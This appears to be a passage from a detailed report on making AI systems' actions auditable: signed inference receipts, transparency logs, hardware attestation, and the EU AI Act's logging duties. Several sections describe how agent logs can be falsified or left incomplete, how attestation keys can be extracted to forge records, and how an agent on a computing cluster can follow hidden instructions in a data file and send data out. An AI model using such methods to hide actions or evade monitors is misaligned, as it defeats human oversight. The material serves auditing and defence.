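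The log also gives the auditor the missing date from outside the bank. If the log accepted the record's digest on 3 June at 09:13, the bank didn't invent the record in August. Tsyrulnikov points out that this date doesn't prove when the model ran. Birkholz and colleagues note that the order of entries may differ from the order in which the bank signed them.

An outside date also helps if somebody steals a signing key. A thief could sign a record in 2027 and date it June 2026, and the signature would look genuine. Figuera therefore uses the log's own time to decide which records to accept. If the bank revokes a key at noon on 1 March, verifiers reject any record that entered the log at noon or later, whatever date the record contains. Records that entered earlier remain valid, including any that the thief submitted.

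Even a well-run log can return incomplete search results. If it holds 20 records for a customer and its operator returns ten, each of the ten comes with a valid proof, but those proofs don't reveal that the other ten are missing. Figuera describes three remedies. The operator can sign a statement that the list is complete up to a certain size of the log, the auditor can download the whole log and search it, or the bank can submit records to several logs so that no operator can hide a record alone.

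### Records that nobody submitted

A transparency log cannot reveal a record that the bank never submitted. The standard says that issuers may submit only some of their statements, and Tsyrulnikov writes that finding such omissions takes an additional rule:

| Rule | How it exposes an omission | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory submission | A record outside the log is itself a violation | Someone finds that record, or approved gateway code submits every one |
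| Counter | A missing number leaves a gap | Every action gets a number, and nobody can reset the counter |
| Session manifest | A signed total doesn't match the number of records | The manifest survives, and the bank discloses every session |
| Callers demand proof of inclusion | An answer without proof is rejected | Callers check every time and want the record to exist |

An auditor cannot tell from a counter alone that the newest records are missing, and AIR's sequence number starts again whenever the workload restarts. The auditor would therefore need a list of restarts and the last sequence number before each one.

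AgenTrust's TRACE records include a digest and count of the agent's tool calls, which is close to a session manifest. If the count is three and the bank produces two calls, the auditor knows that one is missing. But the auditor would not notice a session that had no TRACE record. TRACE also has a field that links to a public registry, but an auditor has to follow the link and check the proof, since anyone can write an address into a record.

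The last rule changes the bank's incentives most, because leaving out a record makes the answer unusable. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this rule in RFC 9943, saying that relying parties shouldn't accept a signed statement unless they can find a proof from a log they trust. It would work well for payments, where the payments system can refuse any instruction that arrives without a proof, but less well for answers, since a customer asking about their rent may not care whether the log has a record of the answer.

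Waiting for the proof also takes time. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, but the log was a stand-in inside the same program, so these figures exclude the time needed to reach a real log. Figuera suggests returning the answer first and submitting the receipt in the background. The customer then has no proof when the answer arrives, and the bank could drop the record before it reaches the log.

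Shaw describes a compromise used in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. The log immediately returns a signed promise to include the entry within a set time, and auditors can discover afterwards if it missed the deadline. The bank's gateway could pass such a promise to the customer with the answer, but somebody would still have to check that the entry appeared.

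### Comparing the records with an independent list

The surest way to notice a missing record is to compare the bank's records with a list that the bank's gateway didn't produce. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor needs such a list if all the other evidence comes from the party under audit. In the bank's case, suppose the assistant gave 100,000 answers on 3 June and the gateway redacted them all. If the assistant had also given one unredacted answer and the bank had kept no record of it, the bank's records would be identical, so an auditor couldn't use them to tell which had happened. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the bank's digests don't change this, because they cover only the records that the bank submitted.

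Disproving the bank's claim that it redacted every answer takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authentic answer with the account number visible disproves it, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unredacted answer. Attestation provides some of that evidence if the approved code records every answer, but it doesn't cover answers that bypassed the gateway.

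A mismatch doesn't show its own cause, though. Zhao works through an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail server lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classifies that email as "undecidable" and notes which record would settle it.

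*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. The program that runs such an agent usually also writes the agent's log. In all 16 frameworks the team examined, an outsider could not check the log without trusting that program. The team gave one program a hash chain and made it falsify the log, omitting a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

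When the team altered logs in one place, people reading them carefully noticed only 37% of the changes. Comparing the logs with a separate list of everything that passed between the program and the model caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program, had left out tool calls that the model requested, yet each log looked complete.

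The bank could compare its decision records with the payments system's list every night. A payment with no decision record suggests an omission, and a decision with no payment may be a failed instruction or an invented record. If the same administrators control both systems, they could edit both, so the landlord's bank would be a better source of payment records.

In Figuera's design, each outside service signs its own record of an agent's request, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. The agent's operator can't forge or alter these records. But an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no such record, and in May Figuera reported that no services were taking part.

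### Estimating the missing records

Sometimes every list is incomplete. For such cases, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the gateway's log contains 900 payments, the payments system's list contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second list includes 80% of the payments in the first. If it includes the same share of all payments, there were 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000 payments in total. The two lists together contain 980, so about 20 payments are in neither.

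Theodoro tested a version of this on replayed agent sessions, using two kinds of activity log and a record of what the agents had changed by the end. To cause real losses, Theodoro killed and restarted the log-forwarding software partway through each run. The method gives a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time, and it did so in 269 of 277 usable runs. If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the figure is 269 of 300, too few to confirm the 90% target Theodoro had set in advance. With the activity logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

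In simulations, a counter worked better than an estimate from several logs when it numbered every action and records disappeared independently of one another. When 5% of the actions bypassed the counter, the range it gave almost never contained the true number, while the estimate from several logs was right in 93% of trials.

The estimate can also fail without warning. When the simulated logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the range was right in only 19% of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. Someone hiding records on purpose would produce this kind of uneven loss, so the bank's auditor could use the method to look for faulty logging but shouldn't rely on it to catch a bank that is hiding records.

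## What can a valid record fail to show?

Even if the bank's record of the rent answer passes all the auditor's checks and nothing suggests that other records are missing, the record could still be wrong about what happened on 3 June.

Tsyrulnikov lists four trust assumptions behind AIR receipts, and the bank's record depends on the same four:

- Hardware: The TEE measures software correctly, keeps its memory private and protects the key that signs quotes.
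- Workload honesty: The software computes its digests from the data it really processed and fills in the other fields truthfully.
- Key binding: The key that signs the records belongs to the measured software.
- Vendor's trust chain: The auditor can get the quote and validate it against the chip maker's certificates.

If any of these four assumptions is false, the guarantees that depend on it don't hold. An auditor who checks only the record, and not the quote, doesn't need any of the assumptions but can't conclude that the record came from a TEE.

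### Software that signs something false

Workload honesty is the hardest assumption to test. The bank's approved gateway could contain a line of code that skips redaction for certain customers and still writes "redact" in the record. The measurement would match, because the line is part of the approved build. An ordinary bug could have the same effect. AIR does not protect against software that signs a false record, and Tsyrulnikov treats a receipt as meaningful only if the verifier accepts the software behind the measurement.

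The guarantee is therefore only as good as the review of that software. The bank can make the review easier by keeping the gateway small and separate from the model's serving code, so that less code can affect the record.

Without reading any code, an outsider can catch some false claims, such as a response digest that doesn't match the customer's saved answer, but can't catch a false value in a self-asserted field.

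If the reviewers miss the faulty line and somebody finds it in October, the auditor can still use the records to list every answer the faulty build handled, because the measurement identifies the build. With ordinary logs, the bank might not know which servers had been running the faulty code.

### An accurate record of a bad policy

Suppose version 7 of the bank's policy looks for eight digits in a row, and the model writes an account number with a space, as "4471 9023". The gateway applies the approved rules, finds no match and allows the answer. The customer's account number then appears on the screen, even though every field in the record is true.

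Siddique writes that attestation "does not prove that the policy is the right policy". Somebody has to read the rules and test them on difficult cases. The record does help with the repair, because it identifies the exact rules and the bank has archived the drafts. After correcting the pattern, the bank can run the new policy over every draft since version 7 took effect and list the answers that should have been different. This works well for simple rules but less well where a language model makes the decision, as in part of KNOX, because a second run may give a different verdict.

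### Routes around the gateway

A gateway can't record traffic that never reaches it. Siddique acknowledges this limit for cMCP and leaves it to later work to extend attestation to the tool server. If an engineer left a direct test connection between the bank's assistant and its payments system, a payment could go through without a decision record.

One solution is to run the assistant's code in a form that cannot make such a connection. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes such a design from Mashin, a company that builds AI workflow software. Each step of a workflow is a small program that can only compute. To send a request or write a file, the program returns a description of the action, and a single component checks the description and carries out the action.

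McCann first enforced this by scanning each program for forbidden functions, but a programmer could get around the scan by having the program assemble the name of a network function from fragments of text while it runs, so that the name never appears in the code. Rice's theorem also implies that no scanner can decide correctly for every possible program.

The newer design compiles each step to WebAssembly, a format in which a program can call only the functions its host supplies, and this host supplies only harmless ones. Before a step runs, the software checks a signed certificate showing that the program imports no others. In tests on four such programs, this check took about 40 microseconds.

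McCann proved the design's properties by hand, and they hold only if five components of the surrounding system work correctly. The properties also cover only programs that run inside that system, so another program on the same server could still contact the payments system. To prevent this, the bank would also need network rules or a payments system that refuses any instruction without a signed decision.

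### The right files, a different computation

The model digest in the bank's record, 5d90…1b, identifies files on a disk. Suppose a weight in those files is 0.7371. To save memory, the server rounds every weight to one of 16 values as it loads the files, and this one becomes 0.75. The digest still matches because the software computed it before rounding. Across billions of weights, such small changes can alter which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

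Tsyrulnikov names other optimizations that the digest doesn't capture. One is kernel fusion, which combines several calculations into one step on the chip and can change how the results are rounded. Another is speculative decoding, in which software generates several words ahead and then checks them.

None of this matters much for the rent question, because the gateway redacts whatever draft it receives. It would matter if the bank had tested the full model for harmful financial advice and then served the rounded one. The auditor can look for the rounding step in the measured code and configuration. A draft posted with the IETF proposes a "quantization attestation", a signed record that ties the rounded model to the original and gives an error bound for each layer.

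For a layer with original weights *W* and rounded weights *W′*, such a bound might be

max |*W* − *W′*| ≤ *ε*.

A small *ε* means that the weights are close but doesn't guarantee similar answers. It is probably best for the bank to repeat its tests on the rounded model and record that model's digest. Even then, as Tsyrulnikov notes, a model with the correct digest can give a harmful answer.

### The wrong key, or a quote nobody can check

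An attacker who can run code inside the gateway could copy its signing key. Tsyrulnikov describes how the attacker might then get a new, genuine quote, perhaps for different software, and put the quote's digest in fake receipts signed with the stolen key. A verifier that checks the signature and the digest, but doesn't compare the keys, would accept these receipts.

The comparison stops this attack because the new quote doesn't contain the stolen key, but the comparison doesn't help if the attacker keeps using the original quote.

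The vendor's trust chain can fail just because time passes. In AIR, the quote's digest covers only the quote. A verifier has to separately get the certificates, the revocation lists and the vendor's information about which firmware is current. An auditor who downloads the latest versions in 2031 would probably find that the firmware of June 2026 is out of date, and a strict checking program would reject a quote that was valid when the gateway made it.

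The bank should therefore archive the vendor's files along with each quote. The auditor needs the old files to judge whether the bank was right to trust the machine in June, and the new ones to see whether anyone has since found a flaw that already existed in June.

### When the hardware fails

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from current AMD and Intel systems. According to Siddique, it worked on fully patched machines with equipment costing less than $1,000, but the attacker must have physical possession of the machine. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which relies on the same AMD and Intel protections.

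Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. In AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company said it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier position on such attacks unchanged. Both responses are consistent with what the companies had said their products protect against, but a customer who reads only that the operator can't see inside a TEE may not expect physical attacks to be an exception.

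Anyone who has extracted an attestation key can sign a quote containing any measurement, including the approved gateway's. They could then attach their own key and sign records for answers that no TEE handled, and the platform check would still pass. Tsyrulnikov advises verifiers to keep lists of acceptable firmware versions, but that wouldn't help here because the affected machines were up to date. AIR has no way to revoke a compromised platform.

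The attack doesn't make the bank's existing signed records false, but the auditor can no longer rely on a valid signature alone to show that a quote is genuine. If a transparency log accepted the quote's digest in June, that rules out a forgery in September but not one in June, when the attack had already been public for seven months.

How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the bank owns its servers, that access belongs to people who work for the party the auditor doubts. If the bank rents them from a cloud provider, its staff would need the provider's help to tamper with them. But the bank's staff could also buy a similar server, extract its key and forge quotes in their own office. An attestation key usually belongs to one chip, so the auditor should ask the provider to confirm that the chip whose key signed the quote is in its data centre.

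### How long does a signature last?

Beyond the four assumptions, the signature algorithm has to stay unbroken for as long as anyone relies on the record, and a bank may have to keep audit records for years. AIR permits only Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve algorithm. Allowing just one algorithm prevents an attacker from steering a verifier towards a weaker one, but replacing it requires a new version of the format. Tsyrulnikov leaves a post-quantum algorithm, one designed to resist quantum computers, to such a version.

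This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether Ed25519 is affected. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both have brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

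Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had supported the US government's call for a faster transition.

Anyone who broke Ed25519 in 2030 could work out the gateway's private key from its public key and sign a record dated 3 June 2026. The bank could forge a record that helped its case, and a customer could forge one that damaged it. The bank could also claim that a genuine record was forged.

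The defence is evidence, created before the break, that the record existed. The bank could combine each day's records and quotes in a Merkle tree and have an outside log sign the root with a post-quantum algorithm. As long as SHA-256 remains secure, nobody can add a forged record to that tree later.

Signing only the root once a day would also save a lot of space. Ed25519 signatures are 64 bytes each and those of ML-DSA-65, a NIST post-quantum algorithm, are about 3,309 bytes, according to *Hybrid post-quantum crypto*, Ratify's documentation of a signing system. For 100,000 records a day, individual signatures would take about 331 megabytes with ML-DSA-65 and 6.4 megabytes with Ed25519. A single ML-DSA-65 signature on the root would take about 3,309 bytes.

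Ratify puts both kinds of signature on everything and requires both to verify, so a forger would have to break two algorithms. This doesn't help if verifiers still accept the old signature alone, a point that another draft posted with the IETF makes about certificates. The problem is particularly difficult for archives, because an auditor has to keep accepting Ed25519 for records from 2026 and a forger can backdate a new record to that year. The auditor needs the date from the outside log to tell the two apart.

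TRACE is supposed to get post-quantum signatures too. In the Linux Foundation's August announcement, the head of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a partner in the project, said TII was contributing protection to keep records trustworthy for their "full retention period", but the announcement doesn't name an algorithm. Channel Insider's *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* describes the protection as already included, but the sample record AgenTrust published in June contains an ordinary elliptic-curve key.

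Some developers have already switched to post-quantum signatures. *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) specifies receipts signed with ML-DSA, but it does not rely on trusted hardware. The bank could get a more durable signature from AFiR or a link to measured code from AIR, but neither draft offers both.

Changing the record's signature also doesn't change the quote. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) points out that the roots of trust in today's hardware rely on signatures that quantum computers could break. The bank can't replace those roots of trust, and the rest of the industry is moving slowly. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports MITRE's finding that products with post-quantum key exchange are already shipping, while post-quantum signatures lag behind.

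### Other ways to check an AI system

TRACE's developers advise using it as one layer of a broader security design, according to Channel Insider. Other methods could fill some of the gaps that signed records leave:

| Method | What it can show | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of inference | This output came from this model and this input | The proof system and the software that checks it |
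| Recomputation | The approved model gives a similar answer | The second party that runs the model |
| Behavioural attestation | The agent stayed within limits on files, tools and connections | The operating system and whoever controls it |

### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference is a file that lets anyone check a model's calculation without repeating it. Suppose the model's owner has published a commitment *c*, which works like a digest of the weights. The proof shows that the owner knows weights *W* that match *c* and satisfy

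*y* = *f*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *x* is the input, *y* the output, *r* the random choices made while generating the text, and *f* the model's exact calculation, including any rounding. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person checking it learns nothing else about the weights, so a company can keep its model secret.

This would deal with two problems that attested records leave to code review. If the bank's serving code swapped two customers' answers, neither answer would have a valid proof for its question. And because *f* includes the rounding, the bank couldn't present one version of the model as another. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help a forger either, since the proof doesn't depend on a chip.

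Generating a proof takes much more computation than running the model, because the software has to express the model's calculation as a huge system of equations and prove that they all hold. Rotzin cites significant delays in generating proofs as a reason to avoid them, though AFiR is a competing approach.

The bank may need to produce a proof only when somebody disputes an answer, provided it keeps the exact inputs and random choices. The digests in the original record would stop it from choosing a more convenient input afterwards. But the proof would cover only the model's draft, so the auditor would need other evidence that the input contained the customer's real question and that the gateway redacted the result.

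### Running the model again

Recomputation is much simpler. A second party takes the archived input, runs the approved model and compares the answers. Each check costs about as much as the original answer, and the auditor can check a random sample. If the bank had used the wrong model for a share *p* of its answers, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

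For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 95%, so 300 extra runs would probably reveal the substitution.

That calculation assumes that the auditor can recognize a wrong answer, which is difficult because even the approved model may answer differently on a second run. According to Tsyrulnikov, a future version of AIR might record settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the wording is) and the random seed. A verifier could then reject a record with unexpected settings, but still couldn't confirm by recomputation that the model had used the recorded settings.

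The auditor could use a looser test. The second party would run the recorded answer through the approved model, rather than generate a new one, and measure the probability the model assigns to each word. Answers from a much smaller model should get lower probabilities on average. This might expose a bank that had used a cheap substitute for thousands of answers, but it would be weak evidence about a single disputed answer. The second party would also need the customers' questions and the model's weights, and a bank that rents its model may not be able to provide the weights.

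### AEGIS: attesting behaviour

An approved agent running approved code can still do something its user did not want. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on shared scientific computing clusters. An agent there may read a data file containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them with all of its legitimate user's access rights. It can then send data out through its encrypted connection to a language model, which the cluster's defences treat as normal traffic. A measurement of the agent's code would show nothing unusual.

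Their system, AEGIS, monitors what the agent does. Before a job starts, the user or an administrator writes a profile of permitted behaviour, such as which folders the agent may read, which servers it may contact and how much data it may send. A language model can also draft the profile from a description of the task. Software on each machine then tracks the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or end the job.

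In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack, each tried three times, typically after half a second. That figure mostly reflects the test design, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. Watching the agent added more overhead in the worst case, making a program that did nothing but read files run about 28% slower, though ordinary jobs would read files less often.

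In separate tests on prepared traces, AEGIS found all four attacks when it used an optional list of known attack patterns, and three without the list, which is off by default. The alternatives that the team tried found at most two. One attack involved two agents that each looked harmless, and AEGIS detected it because one had written to a file that the other then read. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions. However, the team designed the attacks itself, so an attacker who knew the profile might do better.

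AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. In the attacks on the real machine, the agent typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. That is very little scientific data, but 519 bytes could hold more than 50 of the bank's account numbers. A shorter interval would reduce the loss but use more processing time.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a profile that permits too much leaves violations undetected, just as a badly written policy does. They also assume that the operating system's kernel and the cluster's control software are trustworthy. Administrators protecting their own cluster can reasonably assume this, but the bank's auditor wouldn't want to assume it about the bank, so the monitoring software would need its own hardware attestation, similar to the runtime checks in the MITRE framework.

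For the bank, AEGIS would be most useful against an assistant that opened unrelated files or contacted an unknown server. It wouldn't have caught the account number with the space in it, because the assistant is allowed to send answers to customers.

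## Do standards or laws require such records?

A bank that stopped signing its AI records probably wouldn't break any rule on AI logging. The EU's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to sign them. Technical standards explain how attestation works, but they are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in some of the products covered by Annex I. If the bank also had customers in the EU, its assistant would probably not be high-risk, because it only answers questions and makes payments on request, but a system that decided on loans probably would be.

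*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring after it goes on sale.

Two other articles cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19, as reprinted in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep logs for "at least six months". The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls, so a bank that rented its model would keep the gateway's logs and the model company would keep its own. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks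 and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

None of the three articles mentions signatures, digests or hardware attestation, and none specifies whether the system must store a log entry before it responds. An ordinary log file written in the background could satisfy their wording.

Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database of suspects. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An AIR receipt is signed, which can make it much better evidence than the Act requires, but it would lack two of these items. It contains a digest of the request instead of the input itself, and it has no field for the person who verified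 the match.

Suppliers could argue that the Act implies more than it states. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a regulator might decide that a log which administrators can rewrite without detection isn't appropriate for a system that refuses people loans. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it rests on a general phrase.

The Act relies more on penalties than on cryptography. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises to keep data and documents, and can fine them for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fines give operators a reason not to falsify their logs, but they don't help auditors detect falsified ones.

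### The duties have not started yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The regulation's two main reasons are that the technical standards were late and that the national bodies meant to assess compliance were late too.

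The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the articles they changed. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are not on the list, so their duties start later but are otherwise unchanged.

If the bank began using a loan system before December 2027, the logging rules would apply to that system only after a significant change to its design. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where to limit some duties for products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26.

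### Do suppliers describe the law correctly?

Several suppliers present signed or tamper-evident logs as a requirement of the Act. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft from the company CyberSecAI, proposes a format for logging AI agents' actions in which each record contains a digest of the previous one. The draft contains two legal errors. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act fully applies, although the postponement had been in force for more than three weeks when Sharif posted the draft. It also states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained a similar sentence, but the final article does not.

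Sharif also sets rules for systems that count as high-risk under the Act. Before such a system changes anything outside itself, for example by writing to a database, it must record the decision to allow the action. This is close to the bank's rule for payments, and there is a good reason for it, since a denial logged only afterwards doesn't show that anything was blocked. The rule comes from Sharif, but a reader could easily mistake it for a legal requirement because it appears under the heading "High-Risk System Requirements". The format marks such records "pre_execution", but this is another self-asserted label that a program could write after the action.

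A profile of the Operating Model Protocol, another draft posted with the IETF, describes Article 12 as requiring "tamper-resistant logs", but the article contains no such words. AgentLair's *EU AI Act Article 12 Compliance for Agentic AI Systems* compares the company's price plans with the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which it attributes to "Article 12(4)". Article 12 has only three paragraphs, and the minimum is in Articles 19 and 26. AgentLair keeps logs for 30 days on its free plan and for a year on a $29-a-month plan, and it describes the gap as a natural reason to upgrade.

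Other suppliers are more careful. MolTrust offers evidence for a company's own conformity assessment and says this complements the work of accredited assessors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* recommends keeping the active model and policy version with each record and protecting records from later changes. But it warns that following an open specification "does not automatically prove legal compliance".

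Tsyrulnikov and Beshane designed two of the most detailed systems, and neither claims compliance. Tsyrulnikov lists "regulatory certification or compliance guarantees" among the things AIR does not provide. Beshane writes that RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not "establish legal conformity" and cites Article 12 only as motivation. This is a retreat from the earlier version, whose paper had the EU AI Act in its title. Beshane also points out that logging can support the human oversight Article 14 requires but isn't itself oversight.

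*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, criticizes ordinary logs for a different reason. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures happen when people are confused about who is responsible or don't exercise oversight. If a loan officer approved whatever the bank's system recommended, a perfect evidence record would show the recommendation but not whether the officer had read the file. Signing the logs wouldn't add that missing information. The argument draws on the purposes in Article 12 but, like the suppliers' claims, goes further than the article's explicit requirements.

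This could change once the delayed standards are published. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Sharif's draft mentions one candidate for logging, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1. If a final standard required tamper-evident logs, most providers would probably adopt them, although they could still show compliance another way.

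### Where each specification stands

The specifications differ a great deal in how settled they are. This was their standing in early December 2026:

| Specification | Subject | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 (RATS) | Roles in remote attestation | Published RFC |
| RFC 9711 (EAT) | A format for signed claims about a device or its software | Published RFC |
| RFC 9943 (SCITT) | Transparency logs for signed statements | Published RFC |
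| AIR, version 02 | Receipts for single inferences | Individual draft of 5 July 2026; expires 6 January 2027 |
| Agent Audit Trail, version 01 | Logs of agents' actions | Individual draft of 19 August 2026; expires 19 February 2027 |
| TRACE, version 0.2 | Records of agents and other workloads | Draft under the Linux Foundation |
| MITRE framework, version 0.9.6 | Continuous attestation | Public review draft of May 2026 |

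The three RFCs are stable texts that other specifications can build on. For example, AIR and TRACE both use the token format in RFC 9711. But the RFCs are general standards, and none defines a record for an AI system's answer.

An individual draft has much less standing than an RFC. Anyone can post one on the IETF's site, and it carries no endorsement unless a working group adopts it and takes it through review. The IETF lists Tsyrulnikov's AIR draft as "Work in Progress", and no newer version had appeared by early December. Drafts lapse after six months, so this one expires on 6 January unless the author renews it. Software that produces AIR receipts would still work after that date, but a bank that named AIR in a contract would be citing an expired document.

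AIR also has competitors, and nobody has yet chosen between them. The August edition of Chueayen's receipt draft, also posted with the IETF, lists AIR alongside a format for "compliance receipts" and another for access decisions between machines, and describes the problems they address as adjacent or overlapping.

TRACE has more institutional support. In June AgenTrust released version 0.1 as a developer preview and warned that the format could change incompatibly before version 1.0. OPAQUE contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation in August, and the technical work is now done at the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. In October Kainan and Hershman still described version 0.2 as a "pre-ratification draft".

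Spina and colleagues plan to publish a final version of the MITRE framework after the public review and to invite wider collaboration when work on an open-source implementation begins. MITRE does a lot of work for the US government, but according to the document, its contents are not an official government position.

### Downloads are not deployments

The most prominent adoption figure is for TRACE. According to the Linux Foundation, developers downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Poireault reports the same number as a sign of early interest from developers, and it is not evidence of much more than that.

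A download count doesn't show how many people or companies downloaded the package. Many companies have automated systems that reinstall every package whenever a programmer changes some code. If one such system installed TRACE 50 times a day, it would account for 3,500 downloads in ten weeks, and 39 such systems would account for the whole figure. The real mix of automated and manual downloads is unknown. A download also doesn't show that anybody generated a record, used a TEE or checked a signature.

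The Linux Foundation's announcement names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TII as supporters, but no organisation that runs TRACE in production. In July Siddique wrote that the cMCP project still needed, among other things, reports from real workloads. The same essay says an open format becomes a standard only "when more than one party relies on it", which is a better test of success than downloads. In the bank's case, the test would be met if an auditor or a payments company had accepted or rejected something because of a record.

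There is limited evidence that other designs are in real use. Phala issues receipts to its customers, Conarium has run at one site since July, and AFiR, according to its draft, is already in production. None of this shows how often anyone outside these companies checks a receipt.

### Who should vouch for the records?

A bank's auditor can pay an expert to check a hardware quote, but a landlord who receives £900 can't.

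Siddique, TRACE's lead author and a senior executive at OPAQUE, proposes letting anyone generate records in an open format for free, while commercial authorities charge to vouch for them at scale. The proposal follows the example of the web's certificate authorities, which confirm that a key belongs to a particular website. Anyone can create a key for free, but browsers accept it only if an authority they trust has signed a certificate for it.

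This could help the format spread. The landlord's software would need to recognize only a few authorities instead of every chip and every version of the bank's gateway. Fees would pay for tracking firmware, which is dull work that volunteers may not keep up for years. Because the format is open, the bank could move to another authority without changing its records.

Siddique also warns that a few large authorities would bring back some of the concentration of trust that an open format is meant to avoid, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. The first problem has already occurred on the web. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and browsers accepted them until their makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. An authority for AI records would also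 have a conflict of interest if the bank under examination paid its fees.

A small sign of the second problem has appeared too. In June, AgenTrust's list of platforms that TRACE supports included one called "opaque", presumably OPAQUE's own, beside those of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Users had to contact the maintainers about it. OPAQUE no longer governs the format alone, and in the Linux Foundation's announcement Siddique said that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". But the announcement covers who maintains the format, not who may vouch for records. In July, Siddique had left open whether there should be commercial authorities. Authorities also don't have to be commercial, since Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued free web certificates since 2015.

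The power an authority gained would depend largely on what the bank kept. If the bank archived each quote along with the chip maker's files, its auditor could repeat the authority's check or hire a different authority to do it. With only a certificate marked "affirming", the auditor would have to trust the authority the bank had paid.
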